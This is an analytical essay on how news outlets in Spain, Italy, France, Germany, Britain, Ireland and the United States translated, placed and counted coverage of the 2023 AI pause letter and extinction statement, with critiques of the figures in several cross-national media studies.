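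*Il Sole 24 Ore*, Italy's main business daily, repeated the phrase "dangerous arms race" in *Elon Musk e altri 1.000 leader della Silicon Valley* (2023), again with quotation marks only around "pericolosa" (dangerous). It credited the *Financial Times*, which was probably also the source of the English report. Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, then put the whole phrase in quotation marks, "una pericolosa corsa agli armamenti", so its readers would believe that the signatories themselves had written of an arms race. A full Italian translation of the letter, made with the machine translator DeepL and reproduced below a copy of the *Il Sole* article, refers to a dangerous race towards bigger models and does not mention arms.

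*La Repubblica*, another Italian daily, ran Rociola's *L'appello di Musk e mille esperti*, which includes an interview with Domenico Talia, a computer engineering professor at the University of Calabria who had signed the letter. Talia said that innovation cannot be stopped but that this was an exceptional case. Rociola also wrote, wrongly, that the letter asked for a halt to the training of GPT-4 itself, which was already on the market. Rociola's sentence on how to use the six months matches almost word for word a sentence in *Elon Musk and other tech giants call for pause in AI experiments*, which appeared in Pakistan's *The News International* and draws on AFP. Rociola's article therefore probably contains some agency copy alongside the original interview.

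Translators also differed on the letter's phrase "digital minds", which appears in English in GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the 'out-of-control' artificial intelligence race* (2023). *Il Sole* kept minds ("menti"), and Rociola wrote of brains ("cervelli"). In France, Les Echos' *Lettre ouverte des 1100 personnalités* has "systèmes numériques" (digital systems) and calls the nonhuman minds that might replace us "systèmes non humains" (nonhuman systems). This is a milder image, since people already use systems that replace workers, while a mind sounds like a rival. Because of one translator's decision, a researcher who searched French articles for thinking machines would find fewer mentions of them.

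The pause letter's last line contrasts a long "AI summer" with rushing unprepared into a "fall", which in American English means both autumn and a collapse. The Italian translation keeps only the season ("autunno"), while the French version in *Les Echos* keeps only the collapse ("la chute"), so its ending is more plainly about disaster.

Outlets also translated opinion pieces. The French weekly *Courrier international* translated a *Wall Street Journal* column by the American writer Peggy Noonan (Noonan, 2023) as *Intelligence artificielle. Cessons de jouer avec le feu !* ("Let's stop playing with fire!"). In it, she doubted that a six-month pause would be enough. Worldcrunch published an English adaptation of a French analysis from Paris. Sorting articles by language alone would therefore hide the national origin of both pieces.

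### The shorter journey of the extinction statement

Translators had little room to change a 22-word sentence, but journalists still relied on the organisers and on each other. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) repeated the press release's point about Meta's absence, commenting that the release had made it "pointedly". It added that Musk and Steve Wozniak were also absent.

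Kevin Roose's *New York Times* report appeared in Spanish on 31 May, a day after the English original. Three weeks later, Oscar Sánchez posted *Los líderes del sector advierten sobre el 'riesgo de extinción'*, a digest of the translation (Roose, 2023), on a website of the National Autonomous University of Mexico. The digest keeps Roose's sceptics, the White House meeting and OpenAI's proposals for regulation, but it compares AI only with nuclear risks and omits pandemics. It ends with new material, including the question of whether the industry's "inacabable voracidad" (endless greed) keeps it from stopping. Because Roose's name and headline appear at the top, a careless coder could attribute the accusation to the *New York Times*.

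### Ten Spanish rewrites of one American article

The most detailed evidence on how editors rework a foreign AI story comes from Spain, but it concerns neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement. In *Intereses editoriales en el debate sobre Inteligencia Artificial*, González-Arias and López-García (2024) studied how ten national newspapers, five traditional and five online-only, used Cade Metz's *New York Times* interview of 1 May 2023 with Geoffrey Hinton about his departure from Google. They divided Metz's article into parts, such as quotations, career history and opposing views, and checked which parts appeared in each newspaper's first article based on it.

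"Padrino" (godfather) made up 20 of the 33 labels that the ten newspapers gave Hinton and appeared in eight headlines, whereas the headline of the *Times*'s own Spanish edition used "one of the pioneers". González-Arias and López-García see this as dramatisation, because a godfather seems more personally responsible than one pioneer among several. The Spanish edition is a doubtful baseline, however, because Metz's English headline already had "The Godfather of A.I." and eight of the ten rewrites came out before the Spanish edition of 3 May. Most of the editors had probably just translated the English.

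The newspapers' omissions are better evidence. Hinton had given six worries: fake content online, lost jobs, autonomous weapons, machines smarter than people, unstoppable competition between tech companies, and a threat to humanity. Nine newspapers reported the worry about smarter machines, but only two reported the threat to humanity. None reported all six. *La Razón*, *La Vanguardia* and *El Español* reported five, *El Mundo* and *HuffPost* reported one, and *Público* reported none. *El Mundo* put "risks for humanity" in its headline, but the researchers counted only the worry about smarter machines. Metz had also included two passages with opposing views, and the ten rewrites together contained one.

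Some newspapers changed the meaning of Hinton's words or added to them. Hinton feared that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". *La Vanguardia* put "Ya no sabemos qué es verdad" ("We no longer know what is true") in quotation marks in its headline, turning a prediction about other people into a statement about everyone today. *El Español* added that Hinton had probably not signed the pause letter because he saw how little it achieved and that some signatories, such as Musk, were ChatGPT's competitors.

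González-Arias and López-García attribute such changes largely to the newspapers' editorial interests. They also list Reuters as the author of *ABC*'s version and the Spanish agency Atlas as the author of *Público*'s, which gives a further explanation. *Público*'s text was also the transcript of a video, which may be why it had no room for any of Hinton's worries.

Ten Spanish newspapers had the same source in the same three days, but they passed on anywhere from none to five of its six worries. A study comparing countries with one newspaper from each could therefore make Spain look thorough if it used *La Vanguardia* or uninterested if it used *El Mundo*. Researchers can reduce this problem by using more outlets and by matching each article to the agency version its editors received, with the time it was sent. If a critic is missing from an article, researchers can say an editor cut the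 critic only if the critic was in the version that reached the newsroom.

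## How much coverage the two texts received

Researchers can measure prominence in at least three ways: by the number of stories, their placement, and how long the coverage lasts. These measures can rank countries differently. In a hypothetical example, ten newspapers in one country each put the extinction statement on the front page once and then drop it, while two newspapers in another country each run five short items on inside pages over a fortnight. Both countries have ten stories, but the first ranks higher on placement and the second on duration.

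For the two warnings, the published counts mostly cover AI articles in general, by month, and the evidence on placement comes mainly from Britain.

### Two unreliable ways to count

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, says in its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) that more than 1,300 articles mentioned the institute in "the past six months alone". The institute works on other subjects too, including autonomous weapons, so this is not a count of stories about the letter. The six months may also have begun long after the letter was news, because the same page of the report links to an opinion piece from March 2024.

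Counting web pages is also unreliable, because the same article can appear on several pages. For example, News 12's Brooklyn and Bronx sites both carry the Associated Press article *Artificial intelligence threatens extinction, experts say in new warning* (2023), each with a posting time of 9:43 am on 30 May.

### Six Spanish outlets over a year

Spain has the most detailed national count. In *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026) collected 2,705 articles from December 2022 to November 2023, the first year after ChatGPT's release. They searched the Factiva archive for "IA" (Spanish for "AI") in six outlets: *El Mundo*, *El País*, *20 Minutos*, *Infolibre*, *El Confidencial* and *ElDiario.es*. They chose a mix of centre-left and centre-right outlets, and of traditional newspapers and online-only ones.

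The monthly total rose from 98 articles in December to 411 the following November. It was 207 in March, 234 in April, 316 in May and 221 in June. Two outlets, *20 Minutos* and *El Confidencial*, published two-thirds of the articles, so the totals largely reflect their output. In April, the first full month after the pause letter, *El Confidencial* published fewer AI articles than in March (67 against 83), while *El Mundo* published almost three times as many (22 against 8).

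The search probably missed many articles. It found only 15 in *El País* for all of March, which seems low for a large newspaper in the month GPT-4 was released. Some *El País* reporters may have written "inteligencia artificial" in full, which a search for the acronym would not find.

The researchers then collected all 906 passages containing "riesgo" or "riesgos" (risk or risks). They read each one, discarded those unrelated to AI, such as mentions of "capital de riesgo" (venture capital), and kept those that made clear who or what was at risk. This left 548 mentions, which they sorted into seven categories. (They also give the total as 547, but the categories add up to 548.) The largest category, "risks to civilisation and humanity", had 152 mentions. It is broader than existential risk because it also covers disinformation campaigns, espionage and autonomous weapons that destabilise societies.

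The intermediate counts contain a mistake. The researchers list 282 AI-related passages for *El Confidencial*, but only 111 passages from that outlet containing the word "risk" at all. The monthly figures below come from a later step and add up correctly, so the mistake may not affect them.

### What to divide by

García-Orosa and colleagues give the number of mentions of risks to civilisation and humanity in April, May and November, the three months with the most. Readers can calculate the combined figures for the other nine months from the totals.

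| Period | AI articles | Mentions of risks to civilisation and humanity | Mentions of any risk | Civilisation mentions per 100 AI articles | Civilisation mentions as a share of all risk mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 234 | 25 | 80 | 10.7 | 31% |
| May 2023 | 316 | 31 | 69 | 9.8 | 45% |
| November 2023 | 411 | 42 | 100 | 10.2 | 42% |
| Other nine months | 1,744 | 54 | 299 | 3.1 | 18% |

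Whether Spanish journalists wrote more about threats to humanity in May than in April depends on the measure. The number of mentions rose by 24%, from 25 to 31. But the number of AI articles rose faster, so mentions per 100 articles fell slightly. As a share of all risk mentions, threats to humanity rose from 31% to 45%.

The share rose mostly because journalists mentioned other risks, such as those to jobs or privacy, less often. Those mentions fell from 55 in April to 38 in May. Had they stayed at 55, the share in May would have been 31 out of 86, or 36%. So additional mentions of threats to humanity account for about 5 points of the 14-point rise, and the drop in mentions of other risks accounts for the other 9.

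Dividing mentions of a threat to humanity by the number of AI articles shows how often readers of AI news came across the idea, and this rate differed little between April, May and November. (The figure of 10 per 100 does not mean that a tenth of the articles mentioned the threat, because one article can contain several mentions.) Dividing by risk mentions instead shows which dangers journalists had in mind when they wrote about risk, and by that measure threats to humanity had become much more dominant by May. For a general newspaper reader, the raw count is probably the best guide.

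The choice of measure matters less when comparing the three peak months with the rest of the year. Mentions per 100 articles were about three times as high in April, May and November as in the other nine months, and the share of risk mentions was also much higher.

The change from 25 to 31 mentions is also small enough to be chance. If mentions were independent, two months with the same underlying rate would typically differ by about √(25 + 31) ≈ 7.5 mentions, which is more than the difference of 6 here. Chance differences would be even larger in practice, because a journalist who mentions extinction once tends to mention it again in the same article.

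### Three days of March and two of May

García-Orosa and colleagues attribute a "moderate increase" in risk coverage in March to the pause letter, and they treat the May peak as a sign that the extinction statement amplified talk of existential risk. Both claims are doubtful because of the dates on which the two texts appeared.

The researchers date the letter to 22 March, which would give it ten days to affect that month's total. But it became news only on 29 March, when Narayan and colleagues at Reuters reported it, which leaves three days. The six Spanish outlets published 207 AI articles in March, so at the average rate about 20 would have appeared in those three days. The researchers report 9 mentions of risks to individuals and 6 of risks to institutions for March, and most of these could easily have come from the first four weeks, when GPT-4 was the big story. April is a much better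 month in which to look for the letter's effect, and it had the second-highest number of risk mentions of the year.

The extinction statement had even less time to add to a monthly total, because the Center for AI Safety released it on 30 May. At May's average rate, the last two days of the month again account for about 20 articles. The other 29 days included Hinton's departure from Google, which the Spanish press covered widely at the start of the month, and Altman's Senate testimony on 16 May.

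The statement could still have raised May's count in two days. At the rate of the nine quieter months, May's 316 articles would have contained about 10 mentions of threats to humanity, but they contained 31. If each of the six outlets ran two stories that quoted the statement, those stories would account for at least a dozen of the extra 21 mentions. The statement refers to "the risk of extinction", so any article that quotes it in Spanish is likely to contain "riesgo" and be picked up by the search. In the pause letter, only the last of the four questions about danger uses the word "risk", and it does so as a verb, in "risk loss of control of our civilization". A Spanish journalist could translate this with "correr el riesgo", which the search would find, or with "arriesgar", which it would miss. The search was therefore probably more sensitive to coverage of the statement than to coverage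 of the letter.

June would be a better test than May of how the statement affected coverage. The text of the study gives no June figure for mentions of threats to humanity, but its totals limit what that figure could be. The nine months outside the three peaks had 54 mentions in total. To match May's rate, June's 221 articles would have needed about 22 of them, leaving 32 for the other eight months, or 4 a month. That is possible, but it is equally possible that June had 6, the average for the nine months, in which case the statement had little effect on coverage after its first two days.

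Factiva records publication dates, so a researcher with the original collection could settle the question by sorting the articles by day instead of by month and comparing 1 to 29 May with 30 and 31 May.

### The German monitor

Germany has a longer series of article counts. Since 2021, researchers at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS), which is unconnected to the Center for AI Safety, have counted AI articles each month in the 34 German print and online news outlets with the largest market shares. CAIS's *MeMo:KI* describes the method. The Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, Germany's federal agency for civic education, charted the counts in *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024) ("Published articles on artificial intelligence").

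The average was 108 articles a month in 2020, 122 in 2021 and 113 in 2022. Coverage then took off:

| 2023 | Germany: articles | Germany: per day | Spain: articles | Spain: per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 365 | 11.8 | 127 | 4.1 |
| February | 552 | 19.7 | 156 | 5.6 |
| March | 500 | 16.1 | 207 | 6.7 |
| April | 576 | 19.2 | 234 | 7.8 |
| May | 674 | 21.7 | 316 | 10.2 |

Most of the rise in German coverage came before the two warnings were public. Monthly coverage had already reached almost five times the 2022 average in February, when Microsoft and Google presented their own chatbots. It reached six times that average in May, so more than three-quarters of the increase had taken place by February.

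Whether German coverage appears to have responded to the letter also depends on the starting month. Coverage rose by 15% from March to April but barely changed from February to April, and per day it was slightly lower in April than in February. The chart ends in May, so it shows almost none of the coverage of the extinction statement.

The German and Spanish totals are not comparable. The May figures come to about 20 articles per outlet in Germany and 53 in Spain, but the gap may come entirely from the rules for including an article. The CAIS researchers count an article only if "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appears in the title, the subheading or the first paragraph, while García-Orosa and colleagues accepted the acronym anywhere in the article. A story about a football club that mentions its AI scouting software only in the ninth paragraph would count in Spain but not in Germany. The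 German list also includes regional newspapers and trade publications, which may have less room for AI, while the Spanish researchers used six national outlets.

Comparing percentage changes avoids part of this problem. From March to May, the number of articles rose by 35% in Germany and 53% in Spain. But passing mentions of AI may well have been growing faster than articles about it, as more products came with a chatbot. In that case, the Spanish total would have grown faster than the German one even if editors in both countries had behaved identically. To compare the two countries, a researcher would have to apply the German rule to the Spanish articles, which should not be hard, since Factiva can restrict a search to headlines and opening paragraphs.

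### British front pages

Placement is easier to compare, at least in Britain, where news organisations summarise the national front pages almost every day. The Independent's *What the papers say* (2023), written by the PA news agency, is one such summary. These summaries usually mention only each newspaper's main story, so they would omit a smaller front-page item about AI.

| Edition | Newspapers listed | Led with the AI warning | Some of the other main stories |
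|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 10 | None | The death of the comedian Paul O'Grady; net zero policy |
| 31 March | 11 | None | A murder conviction; the state pension age |
| 31 May | 12 | *The Times*, *Daily Mail*, *i* | Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages; Turkey and NATO |

None of the newspapers listed in the summary of 30 March led with the pause letter. The *Daily Star*, for example, led with a story about a hole in the sun. The summary omits the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun*, so either or both could have led with the letter, but it would still have had at most two of the twelve main stories. British editors had time to consider it, because Reuters' report was out by early morning on 29 March and the next day's newspapers went to press that evening.

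The following day, two days after the letter came out, the *Star* did lead with AI. According to The Independent, it reported that "psycho killer" chatbots "are befuddled by Wordle", the word puzzle. A program searching front pages for AI and killing would have wrongly counted this story as alarm about the technology.

Two months later, three of the twelve newspapers made the extinction statement their main story. *The Independent* described two stories competing for that day's front pages, the AI warning and a row over whether the government would hand Johnson's messages to the Covid-19 inquiry. *The Guardian*, *The Daily Telegraph*, *The Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* led with the row. The three that led with AI included *The Times*, traditionally a broadsheet, and the *Mail*, a mass-market tabloid, so the choice did not simply follow the line between serious and popular newspapers.

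*The Times* ran the front-page headline "AI pioneers fear extinction". *Cooking the Books 1*, a column on a British socialist website, quotes it and objects that the 22-word statement only calls for reducing a risk, without explaining what the risk is. The column dates the front page to 30 May, but the statement only came out that day, and both The Independent and the BBC's *Newspaper headlines* date the front page to Wednesday 31 May. The earlier date probably comes from the newspaper's website. A one-day error matters when a researcher has only two or three days of coverage to compare.

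Editors gave the May statement better placement than the March letter, possibly in part because the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed only the statement. "Extinction" and "nuclear war" are also easier to put in a headline than a moratorium on training runs. But competing news could have mattered as much, and comparing March with May in one country is not enough to separate these explanations.

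### The same day in Ireland

Ireland is a useful addition to the main comparison countries because its newspapers share a language, many news agencies and some owners with Britain's. The Meath Chronicle's *What the papers say* (2023) lists other stories on the Irish front pages of 31 May: the national census results in *The Irish Times* and the *Irish Examiner*, 16,000 victims of a fraud gang in the *Irish Independent*, and good weather and crumbly ice-cream chocolate in the *Irish Daily Mirror* and the *Irish Daily Star*.

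In the most telling case, Britain's *Daily Mail* told readers that AI could wipe out humanity, while its sister newspaper, the *Irish Daily Mail*, warned that an ageing population would force the government to raise either the pension age or taxes. The papers had the same owner and both newsrooms had access to the statement, so the difference seems to come from the census, a big domestic story that only Ireland had. It doesn't show that Irish journalists cared less about AI.

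Searches turned up no similar summaries for Germany, France, Spain, Italy, Brazil, India, Japan or China. Newspapers there may have put either warning on the front page, which a researcher could check in their archives. The available evidence shows that British editors gave the statement more prominence than the letter, but not whether that prominence was unusual compared with other countries.

### On radio and television

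The letter got more attention on British radio and television than on the front pages. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) gave several interviews about it, and CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* notes when each one starts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had signed the letter, spoke 19 minutes into *The World at One*, BBC Radio 4's lunchtime news programme, and 43 minutes into a recording of *The Context* on BBC television. His colleague Shahar Avin was on the BBC World Service after 5 minutes. The first two timings suggest a secondary story, and the third could be close to the top of a bulletin. CSER lists only its own researchers' appearances, so its list leaves out programmes that ignored the letter or covered it with other guests.

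Television programmes can also announce a story at the start but report it much later. In *Isa Soares Tonight* (2023), an hour-long CNN International programme, the presenter opened the 30 May edition by naming the extinction statement as the third of three stories, after clashes in Kosovo and drone strikes on Kyiv and Moscow. Twenty-five minutes later, she had covered the first two stories, as well as the American debt ceiling and a boat accident on an Italian lake, but had not returned to AI. The programme's printed summary lists the warning third and again at the end. A researcher would rate the statement as much more prominent by coding the opening than by timing the report itself.

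In the United States, ABC News covered the statement on the day of its release with an article on its website, Zahn's *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and a 73-second video. The next day, its streaming channel used the statement for the title of a programme, *Experts warn AI poses a 'risk of extinction,' compares it to pandemics* (2023). The programme's description lists a Russian "spy" whale off the coast of Sweden as the second item.

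### "Just another headline"

CNN's media newsletter, *Reliable Sources*, complained that news organisations had treated the extinction statement as "just another headline, mixed in with a garden variety of stories", and that some major ones had no article about it on their homepages. It compared the coverage to that of early 2020, when newsrooms reported on a spreading virus without conveying how serious it might become.

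The complaint that the story was treated as just another headline is wrong about Britain, where a quarter of the national newspapers, including one of the best-selling, made it their main front-page story. It fits some of the other papers better. On the same morning, *The Sun* led with the return of a daytime television presenter, and the *Star* led with a story about a whale.

The newsletter's writer was probably thinking of American newsrooms, for which the evidence is mixed. *AISN #28* (2023), a review of the year by the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the statement, reported that the statement had made the front page of the *New York Times*. It also listed ten other news organisations that covered it, from the *Washington Post* to Bloomberg. The Center had good reason to make the list impressive, and did not say where the other ten placed the story. All eleven are American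 or British, so the list does not show how prominent the statement was elsewhere.

The two sides also measure different things. A printed front page is fixed for a day, while editors can rearrange a homepage every hour, so a story could lead a website at noon and be gone by evening. The newsletter did not name the outlets without a homepage story or give the time its writer looked. Copies of the homepages saved at several fixed hours on 30 May would make it possible to check which outlets carried the story.

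However, part of the complaint can't be checked, because it concerns how much coverage the warning deserved, and counting stories only shows how editors behaved. The newsletter's writer took the signatories at their word and reasoned that if humanity might die out, a normal amount of coverage is far too little. An editor who thought the danger remote could think the same three front pages in Britain were too much.

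### How long it lasted

In June, the first full month after the extinction statement, the number of AI articles in the six Spanish outlets fell by 30%, from 316 to 221, which does not look like a lasting surge. However, *20 Minutos* alone accounted for 61 of the 95 fewer articles, and the fall in the other five outlets was 18%. García-Orosa and colleagues found the fewest risk mentions in July (27) and August (25), which they attribute to the Spanish summer break. Mentions were back up to 100 by November, but the British government's AI Safety Summit and Altman's brief removal as head of OpenAI that month gave journalists new reasons to write about the dangers of AI. The November peak is therefore not evidence that the two warnings were still in the news.

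The pause letter returned to the news in late September, when its proposed six months ran out. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers had lost the fight over a pause but might be winning a longer one over slowing AI down. The extinction statement had no deadline, so journalists had no similar date on which to revisit it.

The letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, says it kept up "a drumbeat of communications" after March, including a video for the six-month mark and an opinion piece by its executive director in *The Hill*, a Washington political newspaper. An increase in articles around 22 September would therefore partly reflect the institute's publicity work. To find out whether newsrooms kept covering the story on their own, a researcher would need daily counts for the weeks in between, when no one was prompting them.

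## Existential risk as a share of AI news in different countries

Five studies compare the topics of AI news in several countries, over periods ranging from one month to more than three years. None of them separates out coverage of the pause letter or the extinction statement, but they give some idea of how often journalists normally wrote about extinction, which article counts alone do not show. An article about extinction is a bigger departure for a newspaper that rarely mentions the subject than for one that runs such articles every week.

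### From a million links to 7.2%

Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos carried out the two largest studies. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, they collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes both warnings. They searched GDELT, a large archive of online news, for 41 terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "chatbot", and then narrowed down the results:

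| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search the archive | 1,218,058 links |
| Keep national news outlets | 235,636 links |
| Keep outlets with a rating for political bias | 163,314 links |
| Download the text, where no paywall or dead link prevents it | 42,853 articles |
| Keep articles that report any effect of AI | 32,439 articles |
| Keep articles that report a harm or risk | 16,312 articles |

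OpenAI's language model GPT-4o did the last two steps. It then summarised each of the 47,731 harms in a sentence and sorted the summaries into about thirty categories, which the researchers combined into broader groups. The existential group covers human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, loss of control over AI, and AI that works against human interests.

| Share of articles reporting a harm or risk | All 27 countries | "Europe" | North America |
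|---|---|---|---|
| Societal (jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% | 52.2% | 50.9% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | 34.3% | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% | 16.0% | 14.1% |
| Content safety (abuse, violent material) | 8.3% | 11.5% | 7.6% |
| Existential | 7.2% | 9.0% | 6.7% |

The Middle East also had 9.0% for existential risk, and Africa had the lowest share of the six regions.

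The 7.2%, about 1,180 articles, is a share of only the AI articles that reported a harm. Of all the articles the researchers downloaded, 2.8% mentioned existential risk, so quoting 7.2% as its share of AI news overstates it by a factor of more than two. Counting individual harms instead of articles, existential risk made up 3.5% of the total.

### The model's mistakes

The researchers report a macro F1 score of 0.60 for the model's sorting, which sounds poor. An F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the true cases that the model finds:

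F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

To calculate the macro F1 score, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries by hand and compared their answers with the model's. The macro score is the average of the F1 scores for all the groups, so a group with 20 cases counts as much as one with 300. The group for summaries that described no real harm lowers the average considerably. The human coders put 97 summaries in this group, but the model classified only about 5 of them correctly, which gives an F1 of 0.10.

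The model did much better on existential risk, with a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.84. The human coders found 38 existential harms in the sample. The model identified 48, of which 36 were correct and 12 were wrong. If it overcounted by the same proportion in the whole collection, the true share of articles would be nearer 6% than 7%.

The published instructions for the model also contain a mistake. The definition given for "existential threats" covers unequal access to AI, fairness and transparency, and evidently belongs to the ethical risks category. The correct definition appears elsewhere in the appendix, so this may be only a printing error. If the model received the wrong definition, it must have relied mostly on the category's name, and some of the 12 falsely labeled articles could be about inequality.

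These mistakes would distort a comparison between regions only if the model made them more often in one region than in another. The researchers give a single set of scores for all regions, so readers can't check this directly. But to cancel out the gap between 9.0% in Europe and 6.7% in North America, precision would have to be around 63% for European articles and 85% for North American ones. A difference that large seems unlikely, since all the articles are in English and most come from similar kinds of outlet.

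### "Europe" is mostly Britain and Ireland

A better reason to doubt the European figure is that 92% of the 7,081 European articles the researchers downloaded came from three countries: 4,846 from the United Kingdom, 1,320 from Ireland and 359 from Malta. Germany, France and Italy together supplied 7%, all in English, and Spain supplied none. The 9.0% is therefore a reasonable estimate for British and Irish websites without a paywall, but it is almost no evidence of what Germans or Italians read.

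Single countries also account for much of the sample in the other regions. In the Middle East, 92% of the articles came from Israel, and in North America, 91% came from the United States. Almost half of the Asian articles came from India. The sample contains no Latin American outlets, so Brazil is missing.

The figures suggest that existential risk came up more often in British and Irish coverage of AI's harms (labelled "Europe") than in American coverage. The gap of 2.3 percentage points is probably not due to chance. If articles about harm were as common in each region as in the whole sample, there were about 2,700 from Europe and 7,700 from North America, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large between groups of that size. The Middle Eastern figure is less certain. On the same assumption, it represents about 51 articles mentioning existential risk out of 570. The North American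 rate would have given 38, and a difference of 13 articles could be chance.

Europe's lead may also be partly because its news media list more harms in general. Europe is ahead of North America in all five rows of the table, and its lead is proportionally larger for content safety than for existential risk.

The researchers also found more coverage of existential risk in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%), so a country's figure depends partly on which outlets are free to read. Their most striking figure, 23.1% for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, probably comes from very few articles. The share for societal risks in the same outlets is 61.5%, and a sample of 13 articles, with 3 on existential risk and 8 on societal risks, would give both percentages.

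The main weakness of these figures as evidence about the two texts is that the researchers pooled all 34 months of coverage. If each of the 157 outlets with articles about harm had published one article on the pause letter and one on the extinction statement, and the model had labelled them all existential, those 314 articles would make up 27% of the roughly 1,180 articles labelled that way. The rest would have had other causes, possibly including the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which was a domestic story in the UK and may explain some of the European lead.

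### Extinction in the same category as malfunction

In their second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham and his colleagues compared six countries instead of regions. They used the same archive, the same period and the same language model, but sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of existing lists of AI risks. The category closest to existential risk is "AI system safety, failures and limitations":

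| Country | Articles reporting a harm | Articles in the safety category | Share | Number expected at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 266 | 57 | 21.4% | 51 |
| United States | 7,983 | 1,604 | 20.1% | 1,525 |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 400 | 18.9% | 404 |
| South Africa | 206 | 38 | 18.4% | 39 |
| India | 1,255 | 186 | 14.8% | 240 |
| Australia | 561 | 81 | 14.4% | 107 |

The category includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, has dangerous capabilities, performs unreliably, or makes decisions nobody can explain. It also includes the welfare of AI systems. An article about machines that might wipe out humanity counts the same as one about a medical program that gives wrong answers, so the shares don't show which countries fear AI most.

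In the researchers' American examples, left-leaning outlets tended to write about AI's shortcomings, such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", while right-leaning outlets focused on dangerous capabilities that could end in extinction or loss of control over civilisation. Both kinds of story fall into the same category, so outlets in Israel and India may also have filled it with very different stories.

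Comparing the two studies also suggests that the safety category is a poor substitute for existential risk. The United States is slightly ahead of the United Kingdom in the safety category, with 20.1% against 18.9%. For existential risk alone, North America, which is nearly all American, is behind Europe, which is mostly British. The small American lead could be chance, but the safety figures show no sign of the larger British share of existential coverage.

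In the second study's test on 300 harms, GPT-4o agreed perfectly with the human coders about which ones belonged in the safety category, and its macro F1 score was 0.90. The first study has a much lower score but is more useful here, because it has a category for existential risk and the second does not.

Israel ranked first, but with four fewer articles in the category it would have fallen behind the United States. In addition, 71% of its articles came from one newspaper, the *Jerusalem Post*. The researchers' statistical test shows larger differences between the six countries than chance would explain, but the low shares in India and Australia account for almost four-fifths of that result.

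Coverage of the pause letter would also probably be spread across more of the seven categories than coverage of the extinction statement. A report that summarised all four of the letter's questions would mention propaganda (malicious use), lost jobs (socioeconomic harm), and nonhuman minds and loss of control (both mainly safety). The letter's complaint about a race between laboratories also falls under socioeconomic harm, because the repository puts competition between developers there. A report on the extinction statement would probably count only under safety. In weekly figures for the safety category, the letter might therefore produce a smaller rise than the statement, even if both received the same amount of coverage.

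### How to measure anxiety in a headline

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) covers more of the European press in its own languages. The researchers collected 1,682 headlines about AI from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release, using one national and one regional newspaper each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, France and Germany.

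They were not trying to measure fear of extinction. By "AI anxiety" they mean the unease that journalists create when they present AI as a kind of alien, independent of the people who build it. They calculated an index of it in four steps:

1. **Record nine features of each headline.** Three concern the way it presents AI: whether AI is the one acting, whether it does something that normally only humans do, and whether the headline mentions a fear such as machines replacing people. Five concern style: questions, pronouns, easy wording, words about the future or uncertainty, and "signal words" typical of clickbait. The last is the number of named people, places and organisations, which lowers the score, because concrete names tie the story to the real world.
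2. **Put the features on the same scale.** For each feature, subtract the average for all headlines and divide by the standard deviation, so that a count of pronouns and a readability score become comparable.
3. **Combine them by principal component analysis.** This method finds weighted sums of the features, called components, that capture as much as possible of the variation between headlines. The researchers kept three components.
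4. **Add the three components** and convert the total to a scale from 0 to 10.

For example, the invented headline "Will AI soon choose your holiday?" would score high because it shows AI doing a human activity and is an easily readable question about the future that addresses the reader and contains no names. "Geoffrey Hinton tells the BBC about his fear of extinction" would score much lower, although it is far more alarming.

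The nine features are also not very consistent with one another. The researchers measured consistency with McDonald's omega, which runs from 0 to 1, and got 0.587 after dropping five weaker features. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. The number of names was a particular problem because newspapers that scored high on the other features tended to use more names, when the theory implies they should use fewer.

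### The ranking of the ten newspapers

| Newspaper | Country and type | Place in the anxiety ranking | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Manchester Evening News* | UK, regional | Top three | +16.2% |
| *The Guardian* | UK, national | Top three | −6.2% |
| *The New York Times* | US, national | Top three | Fell |
| *Ouest-France* | France, regional | Middle | Rose |
| *Münchner Merkur* | Germany, regional | Middle | +19.5% |
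| *El País* | Spain, national | Middle | +12.9% |
| *San Francisco Chronicle* | US, regional | Middle | +49.5% |
| *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* | Germany, national | Bottom three | −19.7% |
| *Le Monde* | France, national | Bottom three | −9.1% |
| *La Voz de Galicia* | Spain, regional | Bottom three | +59.4% |

Three English-language newspapers are at the top, which Sanguinetti and Palomo take as a sign of more sensational coverage in Britain and the United States. This is possible, but the fourth English-language newspaper, the *San Francisco Chronicle*, is in the middle. Newspapers from the same country can also have very different scores, as the French newspapers *Le Monde* and *Ouest-France* do. Language may also affect the scores, because pronouns raise them and Spanish headlines can usually leave out pronouns that English ones need. The researchers added a machine translation of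 every headline, which reduces such differences but makes some scores depend on the translation software.

*La Voz de Galicia* scored low because its headlines are full of names. The newspaper mostly covers AI through local people, towns and institutions.

After ChatGPT's release, the index fell by 6.8% for the national newspapers as a group and rose by 61.4% for the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that newsrooms with little experience of AI were less prepared to cover it soberly. But the regional figure is suspicious because it is higher than any of the four regional increases quantified in the table, and *Ouest-France* had too few headlines to account for the difference.

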